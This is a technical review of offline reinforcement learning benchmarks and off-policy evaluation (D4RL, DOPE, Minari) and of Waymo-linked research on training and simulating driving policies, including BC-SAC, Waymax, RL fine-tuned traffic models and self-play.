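D4RL uses simulators for its final scores because it is hard to estimate how well a new policy will perform from logged data alone. The D4RL paper cites a 2017 contest on placing online advertisements, in which the top entries were not statistically distinguishable from the baseline even with a very large dataset.

*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) introduced DOPE, a benchmark for this estimation problem. Each task provides a dataset and between 10 and 96 policies. An evaluation method estimates each policy's value from the data, and the benchmark compares these estimates with the results of running every policy for at least 1,000 episodes.

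*Absolute error* measures how far the estimates are from the true values. *Rank correlation* measures whether they put the policies in the right order. The two can disagree completely, as in this invented example:

| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Mean absolute error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 10 | 20 | 30 | – | – |
| Method X | 110 | 120 | 130 | 100 | 1 |
| Method Y | 22 | 20 | 18 | 8 | −1 |

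Method X is useless for predicting performance but picks the best policy, while Method Y picks the worst despite having much smaller errors. DOPE therefore also reports *regret*, the value lost by choosing according to the estimates, which is 0 for X and 20 for Y. Ranking is enough for choosing between policies, but *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that people may still need a policy's absolute value to judge the cost and danger of deploying it. Later work on driving planners also uses such metrics.

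The methods tested included *importance sampling*, which gives more weight to logged attempts that the new policy would be more likely to produce than the old one. These weights can grow so large that a few attempts dominate the result. For example, if the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to choose each of ten logged actions, that attempt gets a weight of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. *Fitted Q-evaluation* instead learns a Q-function with the target r + γQ(s′, π(s′)), where π is the policy being tested. This avoids taking a maximum over doubtful estimates, but π may still choose actions that aren't in the log.

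DOPE tests methods under both favourable and difficult conditions. Half of the benchmark uses data with good coverage and policies trained on that same data. The other half uses D4RL's datasets with policies trained separately by online RL, so the policies are less likely to resemble the logged behaviour.

Tom Le Paine and colleagues trained 2,560 policies on ten control tasks and found that fitted Q-evaluation could often rank them without further interaction, according to *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026). Such rankings are useful for drawing up a shortlist, but because they are not always reliable, they would be a weak basis for putting an untested policy in a car.

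### D4RL since 2020

*Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026) describes D4RL as "still the default offline RL benchmark", but the benchmark's original code depends on simulator software that nobody maintains. The non-profit Farama Foundation has moved development to Minari, a library that stores each dataset with the information needed to regenerate it. Minari includes 31 D4RL datasets regenerated by following the original procedures, though they are not identical to the originals.

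Some results changed considerably on the regenerated mazes. Behaviour cloning's score rose from 0 to 20.0 on the large "play" maze, while CQL's fell from 61.2 to 33.0 on the medium one. The new scores also come from the best point in each training run, which raises them for every method. Younis and colleagues note that the maze software and planner runs differ from the originals and that CQL's AntMaze results are known to be hard to reproduce. If copying alone now succeeds fairly often, the new mazes may be a weaker test of joining paths.

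Researchers have also used D4RL more narrowly than its designers intended. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) calls the 12 running datasets the most widely used benchmark in the field. Fu's team included these tasks mainly for consistency with earlier work. According to Omi and colleagues, most later evaluations leave out the two traffic and driving domains, Flow and CARLA. The Farama Foundation decided not to maintain Flow because "it was never really used".

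The choice of datasets can determine which algorithm performs best. Omi and colleagues trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 Minari datasets, adding new Atari recordings. When they drew random sets of 12 continuous-control datasets, the best algorithm on about 24% of the sets differed from the best on the full collection of 57. Results also depended on tuning, varying more between settings than between repeated runs in 92% of the combinations of algorithm and dataset. Behaviour cloning, often near the bottom of published tables, rose to around the middle after tuning, while CQL came last on continuous control.

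Their results support D4RL's argument that the source of the data matters. Algorithm rankings on data from people, planners, scripts and RL agents agreed with one another even less than rankings on randomly formed groups of the same size. But they tuned each algorithm on the same tasks they used for scoring, which departs from the protocol Fu's team recommended.

Newer benchmarks address gaps in D4RL. D5RL was proposed as a successor because scores on the original tasks had become saturated, and it has more realistic robots and more varied data. OGBench has 85 datasets for agents that must reach specified goals. It tests path joining, long tasks and randomness, which D4RL had largely left out. V-D4RL replaces state measurements with images.

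The benchmark is only partly saturated. None of the six standard algorithms that Younis and colleagues tested scored above 27.6 on the regenerated human and imitation datasets for the door, hammer and ball tasks.

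## Training and testing driving policies at Waymo

Behaviour cloning did better than any offline RL algorithm on D4RL's lane-following task, but it has weaknesses on busy city streets. Human drivers rarely crash, so their logs contain few examples of what to avoid. A cloned policy also learns to treat all departures from the human's choices much the same, although steering 20 centimetres too far to the right is harmless beside an empty lane and serious beside a cyclist. Its small errors also take the car into states that the logs don't cover.

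Fu's papers at Waymo therefore use closed-loop training in simulation, first for the car's own policy and later for the traffic around it.

### BC-SAC

Yiren Lu was the first author of *Imitation Is Not Enough* and Fu the second, with George Tucker and Sergey Levine among the other ten. Lu and colleagues argued that RL alone would not solve the problem, because nobody knows how to write a complete reward for good driving. A policy that only has to be safe may drive unnaturally or fail to make progress where drivers have to coordinate. Their method, BC-SAC, therefore adds behaviour cloning to soft actor-critic (SAC), the algorithm that had failed on recorded data in the BEAR experiments. The policy maximises

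E[Q(s, a) + H(π(·|s))] + λ E[log π(a|s)]

The first average is taken over the policy's own driving in simulation, where Q is the Q-function and H is a bonus for staying unpredictable. The second is taken over the human logs and grows as the policy gives more probability to the human's actions. λ sets the weight of this second average. Both terms guide the policy in situations that the logs cover, but in other situations it has to rely mainly on Q.

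Since imitation takes care of ordinary driving, the reward only covers safety. It is the sum of two penalties:

- Collision: min(d − 1, 0), where d is the distance in metres to the nearest other vehicle.
- Off-road: −1 − e, limited to between −2 and 0, where e is the distance in metres to the road edge, counted as negative while the car is on the road.

A car 0.4 m from another gets a collision reward of 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, and a car 0.3 m inside the road edge gets an off-road reward of −1 + 0.3 = −0.7. Both penalties start before the car hits another or leaves the road, so the policy can learn from near misses. In a smaller experiment, this graded reward led to fewer failures than a flat −1 for each collision or departure from the road.

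The data came from over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. The team cut it into ten-second segments and identified the difficult ones with a classifier that predicts whether one of Waymo's planners would crash or nearly crash in a simulation of the same scene. The table shows results after training on the hardest 10% of segments. A failure is any collision or departure from the road, and route progress is the distance covered as a share of the distance the human driver covered. MGAIL, a method related to GAIL, uses closed-loop imitation without a safety reward.

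| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, hardest 10% | Failures, all scenarios | Route progress, all scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 3.64% | 98.06% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.45% | 96.57% |
| SAC (RL alone) | 4.33% | 4.11% | 5.60% | 71.05% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.01% | 2.81% | 87.63% |

On the hardest 1% of scenarios, BC-SAC failed 38% less often than MGAIL and 40% less often than RL alone. Over all scenarios, MGAIL failed slightly less often, but the difference was no larger than the variation between training runs. A clearer drawback is that BC-SAC covered about 12% less ground than the human drivers. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress made the car drive considerably further without making it much less safe, while a large reward made performance worse.

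The reward also made up for missing data. When the team trained only on the hardest 1% of segments, behaviour cloning's failure rate over all scenarios nearly doubled, to 6.85%, while BC-SAC's rose to only 3.38%.

The experiment's main weakness is that all other road users replayed their recorded movements, so if the policy braked where the human had not, the car behind would drive into it. Lu and colleagues sorted 40 failures of each method by cause. In 15 of BC-SAC's failures and six of MGAIL's, a replayed road user hit the car after it had departed from the recorded drive. The simulator therefore probably exaggerated BC-SAC's failure rate more than MGAIL's. But another seven of BC-SAC's failures came from entering the wrong lane or merging badly, which MGAIL never did in this sample. The reward has no term for lanes or traffic lights, so the policy could learn these rules only by imitation.

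### Waymax

Lu and colleagues suggested reactive traffic as a next step, and the simulator Waymax provided it the following year. Later papers list Cole Gulino first and Fu second among Waymax's four equal contributors.

Each Waymax scenario starts from a nine-second recording in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains over 250 hours of urban driving. Waymax takes the road layout, the traffic lights and the first second of movement, then simulates the remaining eight seconds in steps of a tenth of a second, with up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. The policy being tested usually controls one car through its acceleration and steering. The other road users can repeat their recorded movements, follow a learned model that the user supplies, or use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that speeds a car up on a clear road and slows it down behind another vehicle. Waymax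 does not simulate cameras or lidar, so it tests a policy's decisions but not its perception.

The simulator measures collisions, departures from the road or the route, progress, and distance from the recorded path. It also flags movements a real car could not make, such as accelerating at more than 6 m/s². Because of errors in the recordings, replaying the human driver's path registers a collision in about 0.6% of scenarios, which sets a practical floor for the other scores.

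Waymax is fast because the simulation and the training can both run on the same graphics chip, which avoids passing data back and forth. One chip advanced 16 full scenes by one step in 2.86 milliseconds, while an ordinary processor took about 1.1 seconds. With eight chips, Fu and colleagues could run 44,000 scenarios in under two minutes.

Their most important benchmark result concerns the choice of traffic. They trained a Q-learning policy in either replayed or IDM traffic, then tested it in both:

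| Traffic in training | Collision rate in replayed traffic | Collision rate in IDM traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed | 8.67% | 4.91% |
| IDM | 25.15% | 6.50% |

The policy trained with IDM collided almost four times as often when the other cars stopped reacting. Fu and colleagues attribute this to IDM cars braking to avoid the car being trained, which gives it little reason to learn to avoid them. Replayed cars cause some unfair collisions, but this affects both policies in the first column. The second column is stronger evidence, because the policy trained on replay also did better in IDM traffic, where the other policy was trained.

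Neither policy drove well. The reward only penalised collisions and leaving the road, and the policy trained on replay covered more than twice the human driver's distance in IDM traffic. The best behaviour-cloning policy had a similar collision rate, 4.59%, and left the road in 1.11% of scenarios, compared with 4.31%. Fu and colleagues deliberately kept these baselines simple and expected others to improve on them considerably.

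### Fine-tuning simulated traffic

If replayed traffic doesn't react and IDM traffic gives way too easily, a better simulator needs road users that behave like people. *Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning* describes a way to train them. Zhenghao Peng, then an intern at Waymo, was the first author, and Fu was the last.

Peng and colleagues started from MotionLM, a model that predicts movement much as a language model predicts text. At each step it selects one of 169 possible accelerations for every road user, based on what all of them have done so far. The model is pre-trained by behaviour cloning, with the true history as input. In a simulation the input is the model's own earlier choices instead, and vehicles drift off course.

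Fine-tuning lets the model practise under these conditions. It moves all the road users through a scenario, and each one receives the following reward at every step:

r = −(distance from its recorded position) − λ × (1 if it is in a collision, otherwise 0)

For example, with λ = 2, a car that is 1.5 m from its recorded position and touching another car gets a reward of −3.5. The algorithm then makes actions more likely if they led to above-average total rewards and less likely if they led to below-average ones. The model already controls everything that moves, so no separate simulator is needed.

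The team tested the result on the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which runs each scenario 32 times and gives higher scores when the simulated speeds, distances and collisions match the recording more closely.

| Model | Composite | Collisions | Off-road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M parameters, pre-trained | 0.490 | 0.544 | 0.525 |
| 1M parameters, RL alone | 0.320 | 0.239 | 0.164 |
| 1M parameters, fine-tuned | 0.597 | 0.863 | 0.804 |
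| 10M parameters, pre-trained | 0.549 | 0.673 | 0.655 |
| 10M parameters, fine-tuned | 0.608 | 0.877 | 0.825 |
| Best existing model (MVTE) | 0.645 | 0.893 | 0.908 |
| The recording itself | 0.722 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The small fine-tuned model beat a pre-trained model ten times its size. RL alone did worst, which shows how much the method depends on what the model has already learned from human driving. But fine-tuning slightly lowered the scores for realistic turning and acceleration.

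The collision penalty contributed little. With no penalty (λ = 0), the small model reached a composite score of 0.590 and a collision score of 0.834, so most of the improvement came from practising in closed loop while staying near the recorded path. Setting λ to 2 raised the scores to 0.597 and 0.863. At λ = 10, the collision score fell to 0.831, below its level with no penalty, and the vehicles strayed further from their recorded paths. Peng and colleagues suspect that collisions are too rare and noisy a signal to learn from when they dominate the reward.

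### Can simulated traffic rank planners?

A company choosing between versions of its software needs a simulator that ranks them correctly. Peng and colleagues tested for this directly, using rank correlation and absolute error, two metrics that Fu's earlier DOPE benchmark had also used.

The team built 64 simple planners. Each one considers between 9 and 81 combinations of steering and acceleration, predicts the result of holding each combination for 6 to 16 steps, and takes the first step of the best one. They ran every planner in traffic controlled by each model and averaged its rewards, which mainly penalised collisions. They then compared the resulting ranking with a reference ranking from replayed traffic.

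Fine-tuning raised the rank correlation from 0.859 to 0.865 for the small model and from 0.845 to 0.866 for the large one. These gains are small and have no error bars, though Peng and colleagues describe them as a significant improvement.

A bigger problem is the use of replay as the reference. The team chose it as the most neutral option because they could not run the planners on real roads, but in the same paper they called replay a poor model of traffic because it doesn't react. Even a perfect model of human drivers would disagree with replay whenever a planner did something that made other drivers respond. The four models' rankings correlated with one another at 0.91 to 0.96, much more closely than with replay, so replay may be the outlier. The test is sensibly designed, but it needs a better reference before it can show that fine-tuned traffic gives more accurate results.

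### Waymo's published approach

Waymo now describes a system with many of the same elements, though it does not attribute them to particular papers or researchers. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes one large "foundation model" that underlies a Driver, a Simulator and a Critic, which evaluates the driving. Waymo first trains a large version of each, then uses it to train a smaller one that is fast enough to run in the car or in large-scale simulation.

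The Driver learns in two loops. In the inner loop, it trains by reinforcement learning in the Simulator, with rewards and penalties for its actions. In the outer loop, the Critic flags poor driving in the fleet's records, Waymo generates better alternatives as training data, and the revised Driver goes through simulation and a safety review before release. The fleet's driverless mileage now far exceeds the manual driving that Waymo used to rely on. This changes the role of imitation, because much of the available data records the driving of Waymo's own software.

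Waymo's cars have a separate layer that checks each trajectory the learned model proposes, so safety does not depend on training alone. Lu and colleagues had said that a fallback layer like this would be compatible with BC-SAC, but left it to future work.

The Waymo World Model goes well beyond Waymax's scope by generating camera and lidar data for scenes the fleet has never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road (Waymo, 2026). It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that creates interactive 3D environments. Engineers can also replay a real event with a different decision, for instance to see whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. Waymo's announcement includes many examples but no measurements of how closely the generated scenes match real ones. Such measurements matter a great deal if the company uses the scenes as evidence of safety.

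### Later research and the challenge from self-play

Other teams still use the tools and training methods in Fu's papers. *CorrectionPlanner* (2026) tests a new planner in Waymax. *AXE* (2026), an entry in a driving challenge, trains its planner much as Peng and colleagues did, first with imitation and then with RL that penalizes moving away from the imitation policy. Its training labels leave out the state of traffic lights, so the planner can run a red light. BC-SAC's reward has a similar gap.

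The main challenge to this approach is *self-play*, in which copies of one policy drive all the cars and learn by RL, often with no human driving to copy, so the traffic improves as the policy does. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network this way for a day on a single graphics chip. The reward was 1 for reaching a goal, with a penalty of 0.75 for each collision or departure from the road. On 10,000 new scenarios from Waymo's dataset, 99.8% of the cars reached their goals and 0.44% collided. The best imitation models of 2024 had collisions in 5 to 6% of scenarios, but this is a percentage of scenarios rather than cars, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

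Self-play needs a lot of simulated driving. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) consider even Waymax too slow for it and use a newer simulator, PufferDrive. Gigaflow, the best-known self-play system, reportedly drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce Gigaflow's approach in PufferDrive, with some training changes, but the result did not perform as well.

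Self-play can also work from images. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on simple rendered scenes and then adapted its vision to real camera data. In a photorealistic simulator, the policy scored 38.5 overall, against 35.7 for the same type of planner trained on human driving, but it scored 21.6 against 32.5 on the most extreme scenarios.

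A low collision rate among copies of one policy may not carry over to other traffic, a problem that Waymax's IDM experiment had exposed. Distelzweig and colleagues report that self-play policies overfit to their training partners. On their most interactive scenarios, a self-play policy scored 59.5 out of 100 among copies of itself, 46.7 in IDM traffic and 38.8 in replayed traffic. But much of this decline may simply reflect harder traffic, because a rule-based planner with no training partners lost almost as much in proportion, dropping from 29.1 to 24.0 and 20.6. One possible remedy is to vary the traffic in training, as *DriveZero* (2026) does by mixing replayed, rule-based and learned road users.

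Self-play policies may also learn habits that work among themselves but not with people. If they are rewarded only for arriving safely, they could all learn to drive on the wrong side of the road. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training a behaviour-cloning policy on 30 minutes of human driving, then penalising the self-play policy for differing from it. This penalty applies in every state the self-play policy reaches, whereas BC-SAC applies its imitation term only to states in the logs. The mix of data also differs from BC-SAC's, with about 63 years of simulated driving alongside the 30 minutes of human driving.

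In replayed human traffic, the new policy caused collisions in 0.7% of scenarios, compared with 2.1% for pure self-play and 1.6% for an imitation model trained on the entire Waymo dataset. But it left the road in 1.4% of scenarios, compared with 0.6% for pure self-play. It therefore completed 96.8% of scenarios without a collision or leaving the road, barely more than the 96.7% for pure self-play. With three hours of human data, the share was 97.3%.

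Researchers disagree about whether self-play should be anchored to human driving. *SPACeR* (2025) also keeps self-play close to a model of human driving, on the grounds that policies trained only to maximise reward may be unable to coordinate safely with people. According to *TerraZero* (2026), however, imitation losses tie a policy to recorded behaviour and keep it from exploring alternatives. Tests in replayed traffic cannot settle the disagreement, because the recorded drivers don't respond to the policy.
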